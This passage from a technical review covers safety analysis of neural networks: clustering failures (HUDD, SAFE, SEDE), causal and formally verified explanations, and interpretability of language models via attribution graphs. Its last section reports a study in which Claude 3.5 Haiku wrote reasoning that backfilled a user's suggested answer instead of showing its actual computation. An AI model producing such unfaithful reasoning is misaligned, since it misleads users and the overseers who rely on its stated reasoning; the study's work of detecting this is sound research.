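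The head-pose result is weaker than it sounds. An angle counted as "close" to a listed value if it was within a quarter of the interval between neighbouring listed values, so half the range counted as close. If clusters were tight in both head angles but centred at random, each would have a three-in-four chance of passing, and the chance that at least 15 of the 17 passed would be about one in six. The two clusters that failed the check may be more interesting, because their faces showed white teeth, which nobody had listed and which appeared in none of the training images.

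### Clustering by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, and a company that buys a finished network often can't modify it to compute relevance. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore groups images with SAFE, a method that doesn't use the tested network's internals.

SAFE passes each failing image through VGG16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It takes 512 numbers from one of VGG16's last layers as a description of the image and compresses them to 256. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then forms a cluster wherever enough descriptions lie close together (for head pose, nine within a distance of 0.9). It labels images in sparser regions as noise and leaves them out.

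SAFE uses no information about the tested network except which images it got wrong, yet it did at least as well as HUDD. Its clusters covered a median of 92% of the listed trouble values for gaze, 64% for closed eyes and 80% for head pose, compared with 71%, 50% and 60% for HUDD. Part of the lead may come from SAFE's larger number of clusters (24 against 17 for head pose), which gave it more chances to cover a value. The measure also favors SAFE, because the listed values are mostly visible properties and SAFE groups images by how they look. Even so, the result is evidence that engineers can find triggering conditions without relevance scores. In the head-pose runs examined in detail, both methods missed an extreme angle on each axis, where the eyes are hard to see.

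In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) later compared 99 combinations of image description, compression and clustering algorithm on failures whose causes they already knew. They had introduced these causes, such as poor lighting and a misconfigured camera, into the inputs of six networks. Some combinations used relevance heatmaps, but the best ones used features from a pretrained network. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The results held up when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failing images. Using known causes makes this a much better test than using a list of suspected values, though poor lighting changes the look of an entire image and is probably easier to group than a subtle cause.

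Somebody still has to interpret the clusters. In the 2022 study, Attaoui and colleagues showed 19 doctoral students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked them to pick the shared property from a list. The students' answers were correct 89% of the time with five images and 74% with 15. This is perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to include a stray image, although the difference could be due to chance. An engineer has no such list, and may notice that every head in a cluster faces left but miss that the light always comes from the same side.

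### From a cluster to a rule

A cluster contains only failures, so even if every head in it faces left, engineers don't know whether the network also handles many left-facing heads correctly. If it does, facing left isn't what makes it fail. SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs; Fahmy et al., 2022) addresses this by comparing failing images with similar images that the network gets right and writing the difference as a rule.

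SEDE first uses HUDD to cluster photographs on which the network failed. Photographs don't come with a full record of lamp positions and other conditions, so SEDE then searches a simulator, where the settings are known exactly, for images that belong to each cluster. IEE's simpler simulator has 13 settings and its more detailed one has 23.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the better ones. Each candidate is a list of simulator settings. The simulator draws the image, the network processes it, and SEDE computes the relevance scores. Let D be the distance from these scores to those of the cluster's most central photograph, divided by the distance from that photograph to the cluster's farthest member. A candidate belongs to the cluster if D is at most 1. The algorithm tries to make the following value as small as possible:

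F = D if D > 1, and F = S if D ≤ 1

S runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the candidate's settings are to those of the nearest other candidate. Candidates therefore move into the cluster first and then spread out inside it. If they didn't spread out, the search might settle on people with blue eyes whose heads are turned 45 degrees, and the rule could then include eye colour.

This gives up to 25 varied images per cluster. For each one, SEDE looks for a similar image in the same cluster that makes the network fail. This search is necessary because the network can process an image much like the others in its cluster and still give a correct output. SEDE then looks for a close neighbour of each failing image that the network classifies correctly. These pairs mark the boundary between failure and success.

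A rule-learning algorithm called PART receives the settings of all these images, labelled "failure" or "correct", and produces an ordered list of conditions. One example from the study starts as follows:

- if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, failure;
- otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34 degrees, correct;
- otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30, failure.

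SEDE combines the "failure" lines into a single logical expression, like the condition quoted earlier of a head turned by more than 60 degrees with light above 45 degrees.

The procedure is slow. In the simpler simulator, drawing one image takes 20 seconds, and the first search alone ran for 40 hours. In the detailed simulator, an image takes 100 seconds, and the first search ran for 200 hours.

### How often the network fails inside the rules

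Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks, one for each simulator, and on the network that locates facial landmarks. HUDD found 31 clusters of photographs on which the networks failed, and SEDE produced rules for 26 of them. For each rule, the researchers generated 500 simulated images with random settings within the rule's ranges and compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on ordinary simulated images. They then retrained each network, adding 50 images per rule, and tested it on photographs.

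| | Head pose, simple simulator | Head pose, detailed simulator | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy inside the rules | 6.2% to 79.8% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 2.0% to 39.2% |
| Accuracy on photographs | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
| After retraining with images from the rules | 56.2% | 69.7% | 86.1% |
| After retraining with random images | 44.3% | 55.6% | 77.4% |

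In 25 of the 26 cases, accuracy was significantly lower on images that satisfied the rule. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 6.2%, and a rule like that is clearly a triggering condition. Other drops were modest. When accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.8%, the network failed on 20% of images inside the rule and 13% elsewhere. Most images that satisfy such a rule are classified correctly, so the rule is either too broad or misses part of the cause.

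All these rates come from simulated images, and the table gives good reason not to assume they hold for real drivers. The head-pose networks do much worse on photographs than on simulated images, while the landmark network does much better. A network that fails on 94% of the simulated images matching a rule could have a quite different failure rate on matching photographs of real drivers.

The retraining results are better evidence that the rules describe something real. If a rule only captured a quirk of the simulator, images generated from it should not improve accuracy on photographs more than random simulated images do. With the detailed simulator, the rule-based images improved accuracy by more than 18 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for random images. The comparison is essential because new images can raise accuracy even when they are chosen at random. In the earlier HUDD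 study, retraining raised the accuracy of a head-pose network from 44.1% to 68.1%, but retraining on randomly chosen new images raised it to 66.3%. Most of that gain came from showing the network two new faces.

SEDE's gain is probably inflated, though, because the photographs used to measure it also supplied the failures from which SEDE derived its rules. The researchers also retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on those photographs. This makes all the accuracies somewhat higher than they would be on new photographs, but it should not have favoured SEDE, because they did the same for the random images.

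### Estimating exposure from a rule

When a rule is stated in terms of angles and light, engineers can estimate how often drivers meet its condition. They might take head angles from recordings of people driving and the height of the sun from astronomical tables. They later multiply this frequency by the failure rate when the condition is met.

When a condition combines several settings, engineers need data on how often the settings occur together, which are harder to get than data on each one. Suppose drivers turn their heads past 60 degrees in 2% of images and the light is above 45 degrees in 30%. If head angle and light are independent, the exposure is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%. But it could be close to 2% if drivers mostly turn that far when they park in the middle of the day, or close to zero if they mostly do so after dark. Most of SEDE's conditions seem to involve combinations, since in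 20 of the 26 clusters, about a quarter or more of the simulator's settings varied less than half as much as in random images.

SEDE's rules can also be too narrow. PART leaves out a setting if its values are the same in failing and passing images. Since SEDE chooses passing images that resemble the failing ones, this can remove a setting that matters. For example, if the heads face upwards in both groups, PART leaves out head direction even if facing upwards contributes to the failures. SEDE compensates by adding a range for every omitted setting, from the lowest to the highest value among the failing images. This keeps the real conditions, but it also restricts settings that have no effect.

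The loss grows quickly with the number of irrelevant settings. Suppose ten settings make no difference to the network, and 25 failing images have values spread at random over the full range of each. The lowest and highest of 25 random values span, on average, 24/26 of the range, or about 92%. Over ten settings, the rule covers (24/26)¹⁰ of the true condition, or about 45%. If conditions on the road are spread just as evenly, engineers who take the rule literally will estimate less than half the true exposure, and the network will look safer than it is. They can avoid this error by testing whether the network still fails when they move each added setting outside the rule's range.

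A common condition is not necessarily dangerous, since many failures create no hazard. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a system that detects whether a car seat is occupied and misreads child seats with a bag in them. Bags in child seats may be very common, but they only cause false alarms.

### Failures that the rules leave out

SEDE produced no rule for five of the 31 clusters. For four, its search found no simulated image that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found no failing image, possibly because the trigger was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. A simulator can only reproduce conditions that its makers included, so a longer search won't solve this problem.

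Fahmy and colleagues measured how often the network fails on photographs that match each rule, but not what share of all failing photographs the rules cover. An engineer needs both numbers, because the network might fail on 90% of the photographs that match a set of rules, yet those failures might be only a small part of the total. The rest would belong to the unexplained remainder, the part of the operational profile that no known triggering condition covers.

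The remainder also includes conditions that did not appear in testing. As *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* explains, ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Clustering helps engineers describe failures they have already observed, but it offers little help with scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

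An observed failure can be too rare to form a cluster. SAFE sets the minimum at nine images for head pose, so a condition has to cause at least nine failures among the 2,825 test images. A condition that occurs once in 1,000 images and always makes the network fail would produce about three. DBSCAN would most likely discard them as noise, although a driver camera that processes one image a second would fail this way about every 17 minutes. An engineer can reduce the risk of missing such a condition by checking the discarded images by hand.

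The methods also miss causes of failure that are absent from the test set. When SAFE selects new images for retraining, it ignores those far from every existing cluster, because Attaoui and colleagues assume that the test set represents real use. If that assumption is wrong, SAFE skips images that could reveal a new cause. The assumption would be risky for SEDE's head-pose networks, which were tested on photographs of a single person.

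### Searching for scenarios with language models

Engineers can generate scenarios that are likely to cause failures instead of waiting for failures to turn up in a test set. Evolutionary algorithms like SEDE's have done this for years, and researchers now use language models too. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and produces test scenarios for autonomous systems, such as layouts of obstacles that a robot has to get past.

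One language model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and writes a scenario as structured text. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can refine it. A simulator then runs the refined scenario and returns scores for how well it exposed weaknesses in the system. If the scenario is an edge case, a rare situation at the limits of what the system should handle, the framework generates similar ones. It also generates unrelated scenarios to explore other situations. Afterwards, the researchers cluster the scenarios by their scores and look for recurring themes in the written descriptions to identify triggering conditions.

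In simulation, the framework produced more edge cases and found hazards at a higher rate than baseline generators. Each scenario has a written description, so engineers don't have to guess from images what the scenarios in a cluster have in common. But two scenarios can have similar scores for different reasons. A robot may pass too close to an obstacle because it detected the obstacle late or because it planned a poor route, and the scores alone may not separate these cases. The themes are also limited to details in the language model's descriptions, so engineers won't find that floor colour matters if the descriptions never mention it.

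Other systems start from failures that have already happened. Hodge and colleagues describe SERA, which uses a language model to look for failure patterns in performance logs and then retrieve matching scenarios from an existing database. Its purpose is similar to HUDD's, but it depends on the database containing a suitable scenario.

A language model may suggest a combination that no test driver has encountered, which makes it useful for finding scenarios in the unknown and hazardous area of ISO 21448. But because the framework is designed to find unusual scenarios, the share of its scenarios that end in failure doesn't indicate how often the system fails in use. To estimate the exposure of a condition found this way, engineers still need data from the places where the system will operate.

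## Testing what causes a failure

A rule can accurately describe where a network fails even if the property it is based on does not cause the failures. For example, a network may fail on turned heads only because they tend to be in shadow. To find out, engineers have to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the network still fails.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

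The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In an invented example, a network plans a car's path from camera images. It fails on 1% of daytime clips and 10% of night clips, and rain has no effect on whether it fails. A quarter of clips show rain. Rain falls mostly at night where these cars drive, so 80% of rainy clips are night clips, compared with 20% of dry ones.

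Rain and failure are associated, meaning they tend to occur together. The network fails on 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% of the rainy clips and 2.8% of the dry ones, so rain looks like a triggering condition.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. If engineers added rain to every clip without changing the time of day, the network would fail on 4.15% of them, because 35% of all clips are night clips. The rate would be the same if they removed the rain from every clip. Pearl writes P(failure | do(rain)) for the rate under intervention, to distinguish it from P(failure | rain), the rate among clips where it happened to rain.

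A counterfactual concerns one event that has already happened. Suppose a car left its lane in the rain last Tuesday night. The counterfactual question is whether it would still have left its lane if that night had been dry, and in this example it would have.

Association is often enough to estimate a failure probability. The sum 0.25 × 8.2% + 0.75 × 2.8% gives 4.15%, the correct total, although rain causes none of the failures. But the estimate can become wrong when the operational profile changes. In a city where only 20% of rainy clips are night clips, the network fails on 2.8% of rainy clips, so engineers who still use 8.2% overestimate the failure rate by a factor of almost three. They would also waste effort if they tried to fix the network by training it on rainy clips.

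Engineers can test some counterfactuals by editing an image and running the network again, but this misses indirect effects. On a dry night, for example, the car might have driven faster, and the camera would then have taken different images. A structural causal model represents such effects as a directed graph of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others. To simulate an intervention, engineers replace a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculate the variables that depend on it. For a counterfactual, they first infer the background conditions of the actual event, then hold them constant while simulating the intervention.

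### Necessary and sufficient causes of a crash

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have prevented the failure. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that these explanations often include unnecessary changes. They therefore first look for the parts of a scene that matter, using simulations in which a neural network steers cars around obstacles.

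Their structural causal model has one variable for each obstacle, which equals 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is not. All of these variables point to one outcome, which is whether the car crashes in the same way as before. The researchers get the equation for the outcome by running the simulator, so they don't have to guess it.

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full track prevents the crash. In one scene, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for this crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed, the car still crashes because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, so they are a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash by themselves.

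An obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or zero if no such explanation exists. If the smallest one containing obstacle 1 has size 2, obstacle 1's responsibility is 1/2.

With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 possible subsets, so the researchers use responsibility to guide the search. Their algorithm tries 50 random changes to the scene, estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the changes that prevent the crash, and removes obstacles in that order until the crash disappears. It then restores any obstacles that didn't need to be removed. In every setting, this took fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied a lot. On one track with 15 obstacles the number of runs fell from 161 to 52, and on another with 19 it fell only from 340 to 324.

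Necessary explanations also led to better counterfactuals. Yaacov and colleagues moved only the obstacles in a necessary explanation and compared the results with random search and with DeCaF, a method that learns from earlier passes and failures. On a straight track with 16 obstacles and a limit of 100 runs, their method avoided the crash in 80% of cases, random search in 35% and DeCaF in 30%. Their method also changed the scene least in almost every setting.

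Removing an obstacle is a crude intervention, since a car might have passed safely if the obstacle had stood slightly further to the left. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, let obstacles move and account for how far they must move to prevent the crash. They report that this guides the search better than only keeping or removing each obstacle. Letting obstacles move also brings the explanation closer to a triggering condition, which usually needs a range of positions.

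None of these explanations gives a probability. For example, a responsibility of 1/2 does not mean that the obstacle causes a crash half the time. A "sufficient" cause may not produce the crash when other obstacles are present, because the test uses a track without them, and an extra obstacle could send the car along a safer route. The outcome variable only records whether the original crash recurs, so a car that avoids that crash may still have a different one.

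Sufficient explanations can still help with measurement. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) recommends using them to generate new failures when failures are rare. Engineers can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place, vary the others as they vary in use, and count the crashes to get a conditional failure rate.

### Explanations with a proof

Simulation runs test a finite number of changes. A formally verified explanation comes with a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, divide the pixels of an image x into a set A, which stays fixed, and a set B, which may vary. A is a robust explanation if

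|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from it by at most ε on B

For a classifier, δ is zero, meaning that the class must not change.

The algorithm starts with every pixel fixed at its original value and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a program called a verifier checks whether any combination of changes to the freed pixels can alter the output. If it proves that none can, the pixel just freed stays free. If it finds a combination that does, the algorithm fixes that pixel again and adds it to the explanation. The combination is a counterfactual, so the method produces one for each pixel in the explanation. In an example with nine pixels, pixels 4, 5 and 8 remain fixed.

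The verifier has to consider all freed pixels together because some changes affect the output only in combination. In the warning network described earlier, neither glare nor a raindrop alone changes the output for a clean lens, but freeing the pixels for both allows a false alarm.

Verified explanations can include features that a heatmap misses. Wu and colleagues found that the explanation for a handwritten "2" included parts of the black background. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give those pixels a score of zero.

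These proofs can take a long time because the verifier's task is NP-hard, so its running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) applied the standard definition to a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units. Explaining a handwritten digit took about four hours on average, and a small colour photograph took about seven. For the digits, the explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier had run out of time on all of these pixels without finding a counterexample, and the algorithm keeps undecided pixels fixed to be safe. When the researchers labelled such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later checks, the time fell to about 74 minutes per digit and the verifier found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels.

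Other researchers save time by weakening what they prove. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME* (unrelated to the driving taxonomy of that name), calculate rough bounds on the output and use them to free many pixels at once. For a traffic-sign network, this gave an explanation of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, took 185 seconds to give one of 338 pixels. The guarantee still holds, but rough bounds can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation.

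*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) considers one dangerous mistake at a time, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The method picks the pixels most likely to cause that mistake and proves that changing them by up to ε cannot cause it. This took 47 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 1,536 for VeriX. However, the proof covers changes to only about 31 input features on average and assumes that the rest of the image is unchanged.

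That assumption makes verified explanations hard to use when estimating a failure probability. If a proof requires 322 pixels to keep their exact values, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so in the next image, the probability that all of them match is 0.9³²², or about 2 in 10¹⁵. The proof, though valid, therefore covers almost none of the operational profile.

The explanations may still be useful as a warning. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an explanation's size helps to identify wrong outputs and unfamiliar inputs. For networks whose weights are uncertain, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (Falconmore, 2022) gives the probability that a verified explanation holds for a random draw of the weights, so it doesn't measure how likely the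 next input is to cause a failure.

### Which explanations have the right form

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ask whether an explanation method produces the kind of evidence that a safety analysis needs. They start from a causal chain described in ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. In this chain, a triggering condition activates a fault or functional insufficiency, which leads to an error that can spread through the system. SHAP, which divides an output among the input features, produces a ranked list. They argue that making SHAP more accurate cannot turn this list into a chain, because the list doesn't show what causes what.

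They derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS, a guide to machine-learning safety from the University of York. The criteria cover seven stages of development and use:

- hazard identification (4 criteria)
- safety requirements (2)
- data management (3)
- model development (1)
- verification (2)
- monitoring in use (3)
- incident investigation (4)

For example, one criterion for hazard identification requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. Another requires a quantified effect.

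The researchers then judged whether each of six methods could in principle produce output that met each criterion, regardless of how well someone applied the method.

| Method | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
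| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Each criterion is worth two points if met and one if partly met. For hazard identification, structural causal models scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The study groups counterfactual explanations with the non-causal methods. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30%, as it is at these three stages. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages.

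The scores depend heavily on how one reads the standards. The researchers, who did the scoring themselves, take "causal" in Pearl's sense and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. A structural causal model meets the criterion for a directed path by definition, even if every arrow in it is wrong.

Their claim that SHAP is purely associational also needs qualifying. As an approximation, SHAP's software fills in missing features independently of the ones present. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is the correct way to represent an intervention on the model's inputs. Such scores describe what the model does when someone changes its inputs, but they ignore how the inputs affect each other in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal graph to include those effects and separates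 direct from indirect effects. That graph has to come from another source, so SHAP's scores still do not reveal the chain.

### The test on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on an NVIDIA model that plans a car's path from camera images and writes a short reason for it. They ran the model on 1,996 real driving clips, both clean and with seven disturbances added at several severities: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. This gave 77,844 disturbed runs. They repeated the analysis with ten splits of the clips into training and test data.

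SHAP was used to explain a separate model that predicts how far the disturbance moves the planned path. The test covered silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same. SHAP placed the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of matched cases, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random ranking would do so. The separate model also accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path deviation, so some of the misses may come from that model rather than from SHAP.

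The researchers built the structural causal model with algorithms that infer arrows from patterns of statistical dependence. In all ten splits, the resulting graph connected brightness, darkness and noise to path deviation. Fog, motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor were missing. Fog appeared when the researchers accepted weaker statistical evidence, but the other three never appeared.

A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances did affect the path. The researchers attribute the three persistent gaps to smaller effects and to the layout of the data, in which each of these disturbances had a severity of zero in at least 92% of rows. An engineer who trusted the graph would leave rain out of the hazard analysis. This omission is especially dangerous when estimating a failure probability, because failures caused by rain would not be counted.

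Both methods failed in one case, which used an artificially brightened clip. As the model approached a stop signal at low speed, its path moved by 32 metres on the study's measure. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model included a record of the disturbance, but it detected an anomaly in a later variable, which was a symptom of the problem. More generally, the researchers correctly identified the disturbance from its later effects 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common disturbance.

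The study therefore supports its claim that a ranked list can't supply a causal chain. But a fitted chain can be wrong or incomplete, and in this test it was less complete than a much simpler method. Priyadershi and colleagues call the comparison of clean and disturbed clips correlational, but it measures the effect of an intervention, because they added the disturbances to the same clips themselves. Engineers who can run such an experiment can find out whether rain matters without inferring a causal graph. They need a graph to work out how rain leads to a failure, or when they only have records of ordinary driving.

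### Effect sizes that can enter a probability

To contribute to a failure probability, an effect has to be expressed as a share of inputs on which the network fails.

| Quantity | Can it enter the calculation? |
|---|---|
| Failure rate under a condition | Yes, multiplied by the condition's exposure |
| Difference in failure rate with and without the condition | Yes, as the failures the condition adds |
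| Average change in error, in metres | Only if the spread of errors and the failure threshold are known |
| SHAP score, rank or degree of responsibility | No |
| Correlation with failure | Not by itself |

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) show that an average error can hide large changes in a model's output. They tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, on 1,996 clips under eight conditions. Darkening the images raised the average error from 2.00 to about 2.05 metres, a change that was not statistically significant. Yet the planned path moved by more than 5 metres in 51.7% of the clips.

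The 51.7% has the right form for a failure rate, but it isn't one yet. The 5 metres is the distance from the model's own path on the clean images, and the new path may be just as safe. The formula also appears to combine all 64 points of the path into one distance, so 5 metres would mean a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. To get a failure rate, engineers would have to count how often the path breaks a stated requirement, such as staying in the lane.

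A correlation can be much less useful than its strength suggests. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a correlation of 0.99 across the eight conditions between how often the written reason changed and how far the path moved, but only 0.53 across individual runs. In the larger set of disturbed runs, Priyadershi and colleagues found that some part of the written reason changed in only 48.4% of the quarter with the greatest deviations, so a monitor that flagged changed reasons would have missed more than half of those runs.

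Adding fog to every clip gives the failure rate that would apply if fog were equally likely on every drive. Real fog is more common at certain hours and in certain places, and drivers slow down in it. Engineers therefore have to reweight the clips to match the roads, times and speeds at which fog occurs before multiplying the failure rate by how often cars drive in fog.

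## Explaining an output from the network's internal computation

Adding fog to driving clips can show that fog changes the planned path, but not which step inside the network goes wrong or whether low sun would disrupt the same step. To find that out, researchers read and change the network's activations. Much of the recent work of this kind is on language models.

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. The layers in between, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each list separately, using units like those in the head-pose network.

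### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations:

P(property) = σ(v · a + c)

Here a is the list of activations in one layer, v and c are values fitted to labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Schwalbe's detector for "eye" is similar to this probe. A probe adds very little computation to running the network, so a developer can apply one to every output while the network is in use.

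Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations, not necessarily anything the network relies on. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect dangerous requests, but the dangerous requests in the training examples also happen to be longer. The probe may respond to length instead of danger. Even if it responds to danger, the network's later layers may not use the information the probe reads.

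Sparse features spare researchers from having to choose a property in advance. Since a single unit takes part in many concepts, researchers train a second network to re-express the activations as a much longer list, in which only a few entries differ from zero at any time. Each entry is a feature, and many features turn out to match a recognisable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version that imitates the model's MLP layers. For layer 3, for example:

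f₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

The first line turns the numbers entering the layer, x₃, into features f₃, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line adds up what the features of layers 1 to 3 contribute to the imitated output ŷ₃. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷ close to the real output and penalizes having many features active. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, the researchers trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

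People name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and they can get the name wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked some names against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that is possible in few other subjects. They had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

### Patching and attribution graphs

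In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. This is, in Pearl's sense, an intervention on a variable inside the network. A simpler version inhibits a feature by setting it to zero or to a negative multiple of its original value.

Nobody can try this on 30 million features one by one, so Ameisen and colleagues first draw an attribution graph, which suggests the features worth testing. For a single prompt, they put the features in place of the MLP layers and add whatever the features got wrong as separate "error nodes", so that the output stays the same. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features. The contribution of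 feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. This is gradient times input again, applied between internal features instead of between pixels and output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software therefore removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

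### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group then activate "say Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

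The researchers then tested the graph on the real model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

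The strength of the interventions matters too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the altered states. Setting features to negative multiples of their values may well fail the second condition, much as blacking out pixels does for images. Lindsey and colleagues needed quite strong interventions in some of their other cases, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

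### How much a trace captures

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their features and graphs match the models they describe. Every row except the first either covers features from an 18-layer research model or does not separate results by model.

| Measurement (2025) | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the features, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Reconstruction error of the features, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
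| Same most likely next token when features replace the MLP layers | 50% |
| Share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt, not to error nodes | 61% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of one feature on another | 0.72 |

The 50% figure comes from a test that is a little harsh, because the researchers used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones. But the graphs also become less accurate over more layers. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the imitation and in the real model point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grow from layer to layer.

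Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. The other prompts matter for safety because failures often occur on unusual inputs, which the features also represent poorly. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not tell what had led the model to refuse.

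Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap. Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and the graph traces this to little more than a feature for text that follows the label "(B)". The graph omits the main thing to explain, which is how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate outside the graph to find features that respond to correct answers and affect the choice. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

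A trace may also not apply to other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Counting how often one "say during" feature is active would therefore miss many of the times the model says "during", and a dangerous behaviour could be split across several features in the same way.

### A model's written reasoning

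Many language models also explain themselves in words by writing a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer. This passage is not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but according to the graph, it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the suggestions did not change the result.

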